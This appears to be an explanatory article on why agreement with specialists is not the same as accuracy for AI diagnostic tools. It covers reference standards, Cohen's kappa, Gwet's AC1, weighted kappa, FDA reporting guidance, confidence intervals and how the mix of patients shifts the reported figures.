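# Testing AI diagnostic tools by their agreement with specialists

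## Accuracy, agreement and the reference standard

AI diagnostic tools are programs that take information about a patient, such as an X-ray, a photograph of the skin, laboratory values or a typed account of symptoms, and return a diagnosis or a yes-or-no finding. Researchers often test such a tool on cases that a specialist clinician has also judged, and calculate how often the two give the same answer, which is called the concordance rate or percent agreement. Readers easily mistake this rate for the tool's accuracy, which compares its answers with whether the patients have the condition.

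Accuracy and agreement would be the same if specialists never erred. Suppose a radiologist misses a small tumour on a scan. A tool that also misses it scores higher for agreement on that scan than a tool that finds it. The size of this effect varies from one disease to another, and for some diseases nobody has measured it.

### The two-by-two table

Before researchers can count a tool's right and wrong answers, they have to decide what it should detect, which is called the target condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews diagnostic tests, defines the term broadly in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A target condition can be a disease, a stage of a disease, or a state of health that should prompt some action, such as starting a treatment, so "has pneumonia" and "needs antibiotics" both qualify.

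In a hypothetical example, a clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the target condition, and a tool gives each patient a positive or a negative result.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Six measures come straight out of the table:

- Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the condition: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
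- Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the tool flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool clears: 810 of 900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct: 80 of 170, or 47%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct: 810 of 830, or 97.6%.
- Overall accuracy is the share of all results that are correct: 890 of 1,000, or 89%.

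Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the table's columns, and the predictive values along its rows. This tool detects four out of five ill people and correctly gives a negative result to nine out of ten healthy people, but a patient who gets a positive result is slightly more likely to be well than ill. Healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one in this clinic, so among 1,000 people the tool gives 90 false positives and 80 true positives.

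Sensitivity and specificity are informative only together. A tool that flags 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people has the same sensitivity as the one in the table, but it is useless because its result is unrelated to the illness. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. A program that answered "not ill" for every patient in this clinic would be 90% accurate, one percentage point more than the tool, but would miss every ill patient.

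### Putting a specialist in the place of the truth

The column headings "ill" and "not ill" are justified only if somebody knows which 100 patients are ill. If the headings were "specialist said ill" and "specialist said not ill", the percentages would be the same, but they would measure the tool's agreement with the specialist instead of its accuracy.

For this reason, FDA asks for different terms when a test is compared with something other than a reference standard, which is the best available method for determining who has the condition. Sensitivity becomes positive percent agreement, and specificity becomes negative percent agreement. Predictive values are not reported, because nobody has established who has the condition. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, likewise argues that AI studies without a reference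 standard should claim agreement rather than accuracy, sensitivity or specificity.

FDA's guidance illustrates the problem with an example in which 220 people are examined with both a new test and an older comparison method, and a reference standard then shows who was really ill.

| New test | Comparison method | People | Ill | Not ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
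| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two methods agree on 211 of the 220 people, or 95.9%. Both are wrong on seven of those people, clearing six who are ill and flagging one who is healthy. They disagree on nine people, and the new test is right on eight of them. Someone who had only the first three columns would count all nine disagreements as errors by the new test and miss the seven shared errors.

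The example also shows why no simple correction exists. In the same 220 people, agreement overstates the new test's sensitivity and understates its specificity. Its positive percent agreement is 90.9%, compared with a true sensitivity of 86.3%, and its negative percent agreement is 97.2%, compared with a true specificity of 99.4%. When agreement is poor, the new test may be worse or better than the old method, and according to the FDA, statistics alone cannot determine which.

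Some researchers measure accuracy and agreement with specialists separately. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (De Luca, Menna and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on the records of 90 growths on the surface of the eye. Laboratory examination of the tissue had shown 40 to be cancerous or precancerous and 50 to be benign. The model correctly classified 33 of the 40 and 38 of the 50, a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 76%. The study treated agreement with three eye specialists, who judged the same growths without knowing the tissue results, as a separate outcome. This separation was necessary because the specialists had also written the clinical descriptions in the model's input, so the model's agreement with them may have reflected their own impressions.

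### The reference standard

The FDA defines a reference standard as the "best available method" for finding out whether a person has the target condition, a definition it takes from STARD, an international guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. The standard can be a single test or a fixed combination of tests. For infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, for example, it can combine a culture, a microscope examination of tissue and a chemical test. The reference standard must not take the new tool's result into account.

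Even the best available reference standard can be wrong. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* that anyone reporting a sensitivity figure assumes the reference standard detects the patient's true state. FDA defines diagnostic accuracy as the extent of agreement between a test and the reference standard. Measured accuracy is therefore also a kind of agreement, and it counts as accuracy only if the comparison method deserves to be called a reference standard. Doctors, laboratories and regulators decide that by custom and judgment. In practice, a sensitivity of 90% is about as trustworthy as the reference standard used to classify the patients.

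AI researchers usually call the reference standard the "ground truth", which makes it sound more certain than it is. The 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging, replaced that term with "reference standard", according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (2026).

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, lists the usual forms of reference standard without ranking them. They can be roughly ranked by how much information each adds to what the tool and the specialist could already see.

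A laboratory or tissue test, such as a culture or biopsy, ranks highest as a reference standard. It provides new physical evidence, though a person may still have to interpret it. Follow-up over time ranks second, with researchers waiting to see whether the disease becomes evident. Studies of melanoma inside the eye often use follow-up because doctors seldom take tissue there. One study covered in *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Risk Stratification of Choroidal Melanoma* (2025) counted a growth as having turned malignant if it grew by more than half a millimetre within 24 months. Follow-up is slow, and patients drop out.

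An expert panel ranks below these. It consists of several specialists who judge each case and combine their answers by voting or discussion. A panel can correct one member's mistake, but not a mistake that all its members would make. A single specialist has no such check and ranks last.

The order has exceptions, since a better scan that specialists read independently can be a stronger standard than a short follow-up. Many studies also mix standards. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (2026), the reference diagnosis came from tissue results for biopsied lumps, which were mostly the suspicious ones, and from two senior physicians for the rest. Lumps that looked reassuring were therefore labelled benign largely on the physicians' opinion.

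### Why opinion so often fills the gap

For some tasks, no better test than specialists' judgement exists. Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf spent eleven months of 2019 watching managers at a large US hospital evaluate five AI tools for radiology. Their 2021 paper, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, describes two of the tasks as having no absolute measure of the right answer and little prospect of getting one from further tests. One was tracing the edges of a brain tumour on a scan. The other was estimating a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand, which doctors do by finding the closest match in an atlas of images. Different hospitals use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day.

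In other cases a test exists but is too invasive to use on everyone. The traditional standard for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, is surgery, sometimes with laboratory examination of the tissue removed. Few researchers could justify operating on people whose scans look normal just to complete a study's data. *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) points out that even surgery has known limitations as a standard.

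Perhaps the most common reason for using specialists' opinions as the reference standard is that many AI studies use old records, which contain only images and notes. *Annotation-free multi-organ anomaly detection in abdominal CT using free-text radiology reports* (2024) relied on radiologists' diagnoses because tissue results did not exist for all the images. Tracking down outcomes, tissue and molecular tests for thousands of past patients costs far more than asking a specialist to look at the images again. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* (2025) gives this cost as the reason why studies use expert opinion instead of a true gold standard.

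Studies of AI diagnostic tools often use "accuracy" to mean agreement with specialists. Helal, Regala and Rahman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy*, reviewed 15 studies of programs that look for bleeding in pictures from a swallowed camera. Thirteen reported accuracy on single frames, with a median of 98.5%. None compared the program with a conventional endoscopy or with what later happened to the patient.

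*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examines 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image that the program received. Ordinary dental X-rays miss most of the disease. In one series of human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found 27% of the lesions that microscopy confirmed, against 89% for cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan. When a lesion doesn't show on the X-ray, both the dentist and the program miss it, and the case is counted as a correct negative.

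Alkhattab and Bokhary also found one family of commercial software that researchers had tested in both ways. Its sensitivity was 92.3% on 60 teeth when an expert and a trainee supplied the answers by reading the same X-rays. It was 47.9% on 339 teeth when two root-canal specialists supplied the answers from cone-beam CT without seeing the software's results. Clinicians working from the X-rays reached 65.3% in that second test. The tests also differed in size, patients and conditions, so nobody can say how much of the drop comes from the reference standard. Still, only the second figure measures how well the software detects the disease, rather than how well it agrees with people reading the same X-rays.

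### Training labels and test labels

Specialists' opinions usually shape an AI tool long before it is tested. Developers collect many examples, each with a specialist's answer attached (the label), and a learning program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The developers then test the tool on examples they had held back, which have usually been labelled by the same kind of specialists, often the same people.

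A tool built this way can score highly by copying the habits of the specialists it learned from, including their mistakes. If specialists have tended to underdiagnose a disease in some group of patients, a tool that does the same will look accurate for that group. *TRIAGE* (2026) raises this danger for clinical AI in general. Statisticians call errors correlated when the tool and the reference standard tend to be wrong on the same cases.

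Lebovitz and colleagues followed managers at a hospital that tried five AI tools on its own patients. All five had high published scores but did poorly there. However, the hospital judged them mostly against its own radiologists. For the skeletal-age tool, it took the average of two senior radiologists' estimates as the right answer, and one manager wondered whether the developers had trained the program on a different standard. A tool that matches one group of specialists but not another may be wrong, or the two groups may disagree with each other.

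### Reading a concordance rate

To interpret a claim such as "95% agreement with specialists", readers need to know whom the researchers tested, as well as who decided the right answer and how sure they were.

The choice of patients can raise or lower the figure without any change in the tool. The FDA gives the example of studies that include only very healthy people and people with severe disease. Such studies leave out the cases in between, which are usually the hardest, and so make a test look better than it will be in use.

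"Specialists" in a press release may mean a panel of ten or one doctor reading quickly. In its guidance on detection software, the FDA asks companies to report how many clinicians set the reference standard, their qualifications and experience, their instructions, what patient information they had, and how the company combined their answers when they differed.

Studies often don't report how sure the people who made the labels were. Only 17 of the 44 dental studies gave a measure of how well these people agreed with one another. Where researchers do check, they can find a lot of disagreement. In *Enhancing Accuracy in Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2024), two radiologists with 13 and 27 years of experience sorted 122 mammography examinations into four categories of breast density and disagreed on 50. The study excluded those 50 because they had no agreed right answer, and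 tested the program only on the 72 on which the radiologists agreed.

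## Percent agreement, kappa and what they leave out

Researchers can summarize the agreement between a tool and a specialist with different statistics, and the choice can greatly change the apparent result. Two hypothetical studies make this easy to check by hand. In each, a tool and a specialist judge the same 100 cases as positive or negative for a target condition. The specialist calls 50 cases positive in Table A and 10 in Table B.

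| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive (*a*) | 45 | 5 |
| Tool positive, specialist negative (*b*) | 5 | 5 |
| Tool negative, specialist positive (*c*) | 5 | 5 |
| Both negative (*d*) | 45 | 85 |

The formula for percent agreement (the concordance rate) is:

percent agreement = (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

Percent agreement is (45 + 45) / 100 for Table A and (5 + 85) / 100 for Table B, which is 90% in both cases. In Table B, however, 85 of the 90 agreements are shared negatives. A program that always answered "negative", like the one in the earlier clinic example that called nobody ill, would also score 90% on Table B's cases.

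### Positive and negative percent agreement

The simplest remedy is to count the specialist's positive and negative cases separately:

positive percent agreement = *a* / (*a* + *c*)

negative percent agreement = *d* / (*b* + *d*)

In Table A, the tool matches the specialist on 45 of 50 positive cases and 45 of 50 negative ones, or 90% of each. In Table B, it matches the specialist on 5 of 10 positive cases (50%) and 85 of 90 negative ones (94.4%). Overall agreement is 90% in both tables, but in Table B the tool gives a negative result to half of the patients the specialist considers ill.

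Overall agreement is an average of these two figures, weighted by how many cases the specialist put in each group. For Table B that is 10% of 50 plus 90% of 94.4, which gives 90 again. The rarer positive cases are, the less the tool's performance on them affects overall agreement.

### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who never looked at the patients would still agree on some of them. Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 as a way to allow for this. The calculation starts from how often each rater uses each answer, and works out how often the two would agree if their answers had nothing to do with each other. Kappa is then

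κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In Table A, the tool and the specialist each call half the cases positive. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on "positive" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and on "negative" in another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. The observed agreement of 90% is 40 points above that, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 40/50 = 0.80.

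In Table B, the tool and the specialist each classify 10% of cases as positive. If their answers were unrelated, both would be positive in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both negative in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the expected agreement is 82%. The observed agreement of 90% is only 8 points higher, out of a possible 18, so kappa is 8/18 = 0.44.

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as they would if their answers were unrelated, and negative when they agree less often than that. A program that always answers "negative" has a kappa of 0 with Table B's specialist, because its expected agreement is 90%, the same as its observed agreement. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, gives a similar example in which an observer who says "no" to everything agrees with a colleague on 80 cases out of 100 and has a kappa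 of 0.

Kappa leaves out the direction of the disagreements. FDA's 2007 guidance has an example in which two new tests each agree with an older method on 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. The first test misses 19 of the 59 people the older method calls positive and flags one person it calls negative. The second misses one of 41 and flags 19. Positive percent agreement is 67.8% for the first test and 97.6% for the second, but kappa is 0.78 for both because its formula treats the two kinds of disagreement the same way. For patients, a miss can mean an undiagnosed illness, while an extra flag can mean unnecessary follow-up.

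### The dispute over prevalence

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to tables like B, in which agreement is high and kappa is low, and called the result a paradox. Statisticians have argued since then about whether it shows a fault in kappa or whether kappa works as intended.

The argument for the second view is that a high agreement rate proves little when one answer is much more common than the other. Vach and Gerke (2023) calculate in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that two raters who give unrelated answers agree on 50% of cases if each says "positive" half the time, on 58% if each says it 70% of the time, and on 82% if each says it 90% of the time. If each rater gives the rarer answer in 10% of cases, they must agree on at least 80% of cases, so the 90% agreement in Table B is only halfway between the lowest possible rate and perfect agreement.

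*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) counters the critics' case with a related point from Kraemer and colleagues (2002), that any measure has trouble reaching high reliability in a very homogeneous group. If nearly all the patients are alike, raters have few real differences to detect.

The critics can reply that kappa falls as a condition becomes rarer, even when the raters are just as accurate. Bland gives a formula for two observers who each have the same probability of being correct on every case, whether or not the patient is ill. If that probability is 95% and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of cases at any prevalence. Their kappa is 0.81 when half the patients have the condition, 0.61 when a tenth do, and 0.14 when one in a hundred does. A low kappa can therefore result from inaccurate raters or a rare disease, and kappas from clinics with different patients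 are not comparable. Bland adds that a study which deliberately includes extra cases of a rare condition will report a higher kappa than the same raters would get in the population.

With very small samples, kappa can be zero even when two raters agree on almost every item. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for geographic data, two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models on one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. The formula gives zero when one rater assigns the same score to every item and the other gives one item a different score.

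#### Reliability and agreement

De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, argue that percent agreement and kappa measure different things. They compare kappa with weighing scales that are off by half a kilogram. That error is small among adults, who may weigh from 50 kg to over 100 kg, but large among newborn babies, who weigh about 1.5 kg to 5 kg. The scales are equally accurate in both groups, but they reliably distinguish one person from another only among adults. Kappa measures how well raters distinguish between patients, because it relates the raters' errors to the variety in the sample. A doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would give the same patient the same diagnosis needs a measure of the error itself.

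De Vet and colleagues recommend "specific agreement" for doctors. It is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) for positive answers and 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*) for negative ones, where *a* is the number of cases both raters call positive, *d* is the number both call negative, and *b* and *c* count their disagreements. Their example uses invented figures that mimic a real study, in which two rheumatologists looked for worsening joint damage in X-rays from 46 patients. The rheumatologists agreed on 38 of the 46 whether or not they knew the order of the X-rays, but kappa was 0.45 when they knew it and 0.63 when they did not. Hiding the order lowered specific agreement on "worse" from 89.2% to 76.5% and raised it on "not worse" from 55.6% to 86.2%.

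Specific agreement suits comparing two colleagues of equal standing. It is less suited to testing a tool against a specialist, because it averages the two kinds of disagreement. On positive answers it is 80% for both of FDA's tests, although one misses 19 of the older method's positives and the other misses one. Positive and negative percent agreement measure the two kinds separately.

#### AC1

Kilem Gwet took the view that kappa's chance term was wrong. It treats every rating as though the rater might have assigned it at random, and Gwet considered that unacceptable. *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) introduced an alternative called AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but replaces the expected agreement with

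2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of positive answers from the two raters. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some cases and toss a coin for the rest. Two coin-tossers agree half the time, so the agreement due to chance is half the share of cases that involve a coin toss. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), which is largest when the answers are evenly split. The estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

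For Table A, π is 0.5, the chance term is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. For Table B, π is 0.1, the chance term is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. With agreement at 90% in both tables, AC1 rises and kappa falls as the positive answer becomes rarer.

Vach and Gerke object that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree*, so AC1 compares agreement with the wrong benchmark. They show that if two raters each give one answer 90% of the time and agree as little as those rates allow, AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, gives a medical example. Two radiologists read 200 scans, and each calls five abnormal, with no scan in common. They agree on 95% of the scans, the 190 that both call normal.

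| | Table A | Table B | The two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Positive percent agreement | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Negative percent agreement | 90% | 94.4% | 97.4% |

AC1 still has a practical advantage. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports that Konstantinidis and colleagues found in simulations that AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and recommended it for small samples with a rare answer. The paper also describes a third coefficient, PABAK, which always sets the chance term at 0.5. For a yes-or-no answer, PABAK equals twice the percent agreement minus one, so it gives 0.80 for both tables and adds no information to percent agreement.

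Percent agreement can be high even when two radiologists never find the same abnormality, so its stability is of little use. Kappa does better on that example, but a reader who sees only "κ = 0.44" cannot tell whether a tool misses half of the specialist's positive cases or flags too many healthy people. The four counts in the two-by-two table show how often each happens, and readers can use them to calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

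### Graded scales and weighted kappa

Many tools return a grade instead of a yes or no, such as the severity of a disease from 0 to 4. Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch as a complete failure, so confusing grade 0 with grade 4 is no worse than confusing grade 0 with grade 1. Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 to give partial credit for near misses:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

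Weighted kappa counts each disagreement by how many grades apart the two answers are. A two-grade error counts twice as much as a one-grade error with linear weights, which use the distance itself, and four times as much with quadratic weights, which use its square. On a five-grade scale, a one-grade error earns 75% of full credit with linear weights and 94% with quadratic weights (van Oest, 2023, *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*). Van Oest cites a comparison of 20 published tables in which quadratic weights gave the higher kappa in 19.

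Partial credit for near misses is a problem when a difference of one grade changes what happens to the patient. Suppose a specialist sorts 100 patients into five grades, with 20 in each, and the clinic refers everyone at grade 2 or above. One tool matches the specialist except that it places all the grade 2 patients at grade 1, so the clinic would not refer them. Another matches the specialist except that it places all the grade 4 patients at grade 3, so the clinic would still refer them.

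| | Grade 2 called grade 1 | Grade 4 called grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear kappa | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Patients referred, of the specialist's 60 | 40 | 60 |

The average squared distance between the tool's grades and the specialist's is 0.20, because they differ by one grade for 20% of patients. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, the average would be 4.2, so kappa is 1 − 0.20/4.2 = 0.95. The tool that fails to refer a third of the patients who need referral scores slightly higher than the tool that refers them all.

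Linear weights don't fix this, because they too depend only on distance. They do avoid a separate defect described in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012). Warrens compared three tables on a three-grade scale that differed only in how often the raters agreed on the middle grade. Exact agreement rose from 45% to 68% to 84%, and linear kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, but quadratic kappa was 0.500 each time. Quadratic kappa is unaffected by agreement on the middle grade whenever one rater uses the grades symmetrically around it, for example by choosing the lowest and the highest equally often. Warrens recommends linear weights for reporting a single number.

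Researchers can also choose weights that fit the decision. Van Oest advises setting them before collecting data and using harsher ones where small disagreements are serious. For a referral decision, the clearest choice is to merge the grades on each side of the threshold and report positive and negative percent agreement for "refer". In the example, the tool that confuses grades 2 and 1 then has a positive percent agreement of 40/60, or 67%.

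### The verbal labels

Papers often translate kappa into words such as "substantial" or "almost perfect", which come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They were analysing how two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, classified patients who might have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same one of four categories for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch wanted consistent names for the strength of agreement in this example, and called their divisions "clearly arbitrary". The statistician Douglas Altman published slightly different labels in 1991, which Bland prefers because "almost perfect" seems "too good to be true".

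| Kappa | Below 0 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.41 to 0.60 | 0.61 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Poor | Slight | Fair | Moderate | Substantial | Almost perfect |
| Altman | – | Poor | Fair | Moderate | Good | Very good |

Table A's kappa of 0.80 is "substantial", and turning one of its ten disagreements into an agreement would make it "almost perfect". The labels also depend on prevalence, because kappa does. Bland's two observers are each correct 95% of the time, but their agreement is "almost perfect" when half the patients are ill and "slight" when one in a hundred is ill.

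Some researchers apply the labels to AC1, which usually gives larger values than kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same ratings were "moderate" by one coefficient and "substantial" by the other. Vach and Gerke object to this use of the labels, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. The labels also don't reflect how serious an error would be. A kappa of 0.7 may be good enough for sorting records in a research archive but too low for deciding who has surgery.

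### What FDA asks companies to report

FDA's guidance of March 2007 deals with many of these problems by regulating the vocabulary. It covers applications to market diagnostic tests with two possible results, and it sets out what a company should do in four situations:

1. If a reference standard is available, the company compares the test with it and reports sensitivity and specificity.
2. If a reference standard exists but is impractical to use on everyone, the company applies it to some of the patients, for example a random subset, and adjusts the calculation to allow for the rest.
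3. If there is none, the company considers whether an expert panel could construct one from clinical criteria, independently of the new test's results.
4. If that is impossible too, the company reports positive and negative percent agreement instead.

Under the third option, a company can legitimately report "sensitivity" against a standard that experts have constructed. The reported figure therefore may not come from comparison with a biopsy or a laboratory test, and FDA asks companies to describe the constructed standard clearly on the test's label.

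Companies that report agreement should publish the two-by-two table, describe the comparison method, and give positive and negative percent agreement as fractions as well as percentages, with confidence intervals. They should also say which method's results they used as the denominator. In FDA's example of 572 people, the new test finds 40 of the comparison method's 59 positives, so its positive percent agreement is 67.8%. Dividing 40 by the new test's own 41 positives would give 97.6%. FDA discourages companies from using overall agreement or kappa on its own to describe a test's performance.

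Some tools can also return "uncertain". The FDA warns against dropping these cases because doing so will probably bias the result. One option it offers is to calculate everything twice, counting the uncertain results first as positive and then as negative.

FDA's website still listed the guidance as final in September 2026. It makes recommendations, so companies may take another approach that satisfies the law. It does not cover tests that give more than two ordered results, such as the severity grades that weighted kappa is meant for.

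### Confidence intervals for small samples

A concordance rate from a few cases may be far from the rate the tool would reach on many similar patients. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that rate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small samples with high agreement. For 18 agreements in 20 cases it gives a range of 77% to 103%, which is impossible. FDA's examples use the score interval instead, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96:

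(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 18 of 20, this becomes (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or 69.9% to 97.2%.

| Agreements | Concordance rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

Even 20 agreements out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of 84%.

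The width of the confidence interval for positive percent agreement depends on how many cases the specialist calls positive, which may be a small part of the sample. In Table B the tool agrees on 5 of 10 positive cases, and the interval runs from 24% to 76%. Narrowing it to about ten points either side would take about 96 positive cases, or about 960 patients if one in ten is positive. The interval for kappa is also wide. By Bland's approximate formula, Table B's kappa of 0.44 has an interval from 0.12 to 0.77, or from "slight" to "substantial" agreement.

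These formulas assume that each case comes from a different patient. If a study counts ten images from one person as ten cases, the interval will usually be too narrow, because the tool's results on images of the same person tend to be right or wrong together. The interval also reflects only the chance involved in which patients were sampled. FDA points out that testing more people does not reduce bias, so a study that leaves out difficult patients, or relies on a specialist who often makes mistakes, can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong figure.

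## How the mix of patients changes the reported figure

A tool's concordance rate can change a great deal when only the patients change. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98% for some disease, and researchers compare it with a perfect reference standard, one that never errs. Overall agreement is again a weighted average of the two figures:

agreement = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

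For 1,000 patients, the expected results at three different prevalences are:

| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tool positive | 300 | 60 | 6 |
| Ill, tool negative | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| Well, tool negative | 490 | 882 | 970 |
| Well, tool positive | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Agreement | 79% | 94% | 98% |

The tool misses 40% of the ill patients in every column, but its agreement rises from 79% to 98% because it seldom errs on well people, who make up a growing share of the patients. A developer who started with a test set that was half ill and half well could raise agreement from 79% to 94% without changing the software, by adding four well people for every person already in the set.

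The figure can also fall as the illness becomes rarer. A tool with the two numbers swapped, 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity, also scores 79% when half the patients are ill, but 64% at 10% prevalence and 60% at 1%. In a screening programme, where few people are ill, the first tool looks far better, although it misses 40% of the ill people and the second misses 2%.

### What a positive result is worth

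A tool's agreement with a reference standard can stay the same even when a condition is so rare that almost all of the tool's positive results are wrong. If a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, it agrees with a perfect reference standard on 90% of patients at any prevalence, because prevalence changes only how the two equal figures are weighted.

| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% |
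|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| True positives per 1,000 people | 450 | 90 | 9 |
| False positives per 1,000 people | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

A positive result multiplies a person's odds of being ill by the tool's likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For this tool, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. At 50% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 9 to 1. At 10%, they start at 1 to 9 and become 1 to 1. At 1%, they start at 1 to 99 and become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so eleven of every twelve people with a positive result are not ill.

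The mix of patients matters when a tool moves from one setting to another. Hospital specialists mostly see people whom another doctor already suspects of being ill, while screening programmes invite people who feel fine. A positive predictive value of 90% measured in a hospital is therefore not useful to a screening programme. At 1% prevalence, a tool with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.1% for even half of its positive results to be correct. The F1 score, which AI papers often use to combine sensitivity and positive predictive value in a single number, falls along with the predictive value.

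The negative predictive value moves the other way. The 99.9% in the last column is less impressive than it sounds, because 99% of the people in that column did not have the disease.

Anyone who knows a tool's sensitivity and specificity can work out its predictive values for a new clinic from the prevalence of the condition there. The calculation assumes that the tool would have the same sensitivity and specificity in that clinic, which is often untrue.

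### A common condition hidden by a balanced test set

Many tools choose among several conditions instead of answering yes or no. Developers often test these on the same number of cases of each condition, because a random sample of 1,000 patients from a clinic might include only three or four with a rare disease, too few to measure how well the tool identifies it.

Suppose a developer tests a diagnostic tool on ten skin diseases, with 100 cases of each. The tool agrees with the specialist in 98% of cases for nine of the diseases, but in 50% of cases for the tenth, eczema. Its overall agreement is (9 × 98 + 50) / 1,000, or 93%. At a clinic where 60% of patients have eczema and the rest have the other nine diseases, agreement would be 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 50%, or 69%.

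Another tool that agrees with the specialist on 90% of cases of every condition would score lower than the first on the balanced test set (90% against 93%) but much higher in the clinic (90% against 69%). The first tool scores higher only where fewer than one patient in six has eczema.

The calculation that gave 69% is called reweighting. The clinic multiplies the tool's agreement on each condition by the share of its own patients who have that condition, and adds up the results. Epidemiologists call the same method direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. The agreement rate for each condition has to come from the study, so the clinic can't do the calculation if the developer publishes only the pooled 93%.

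Reweighting increases the effect of uncertainty about conditions that are common in the clinic. The 50% rate for eczema comes from 100 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Eczema makes up a tenth of the balanced test set, so this uncertainty shifts the overall figure by only one percentage point either way. It makes up six tenths of the clinic's cases, so there the 69% could be anywhere from 63% to 75% because of this uncertainty alone. A developer who expects to sell to such clinics would do better to test several hundred cases of eczema.

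Conditions missing from the test set are a harder problem, because the test gives no agreement rate for them that could be reweighted. If 15% of the clinic's patients have a disease that isn't among the ten the tool can choose from, the tool will be wrong about all of them. Overall agreement then falls from 69% to 59%, even if agreement on the other patients is as predicted.

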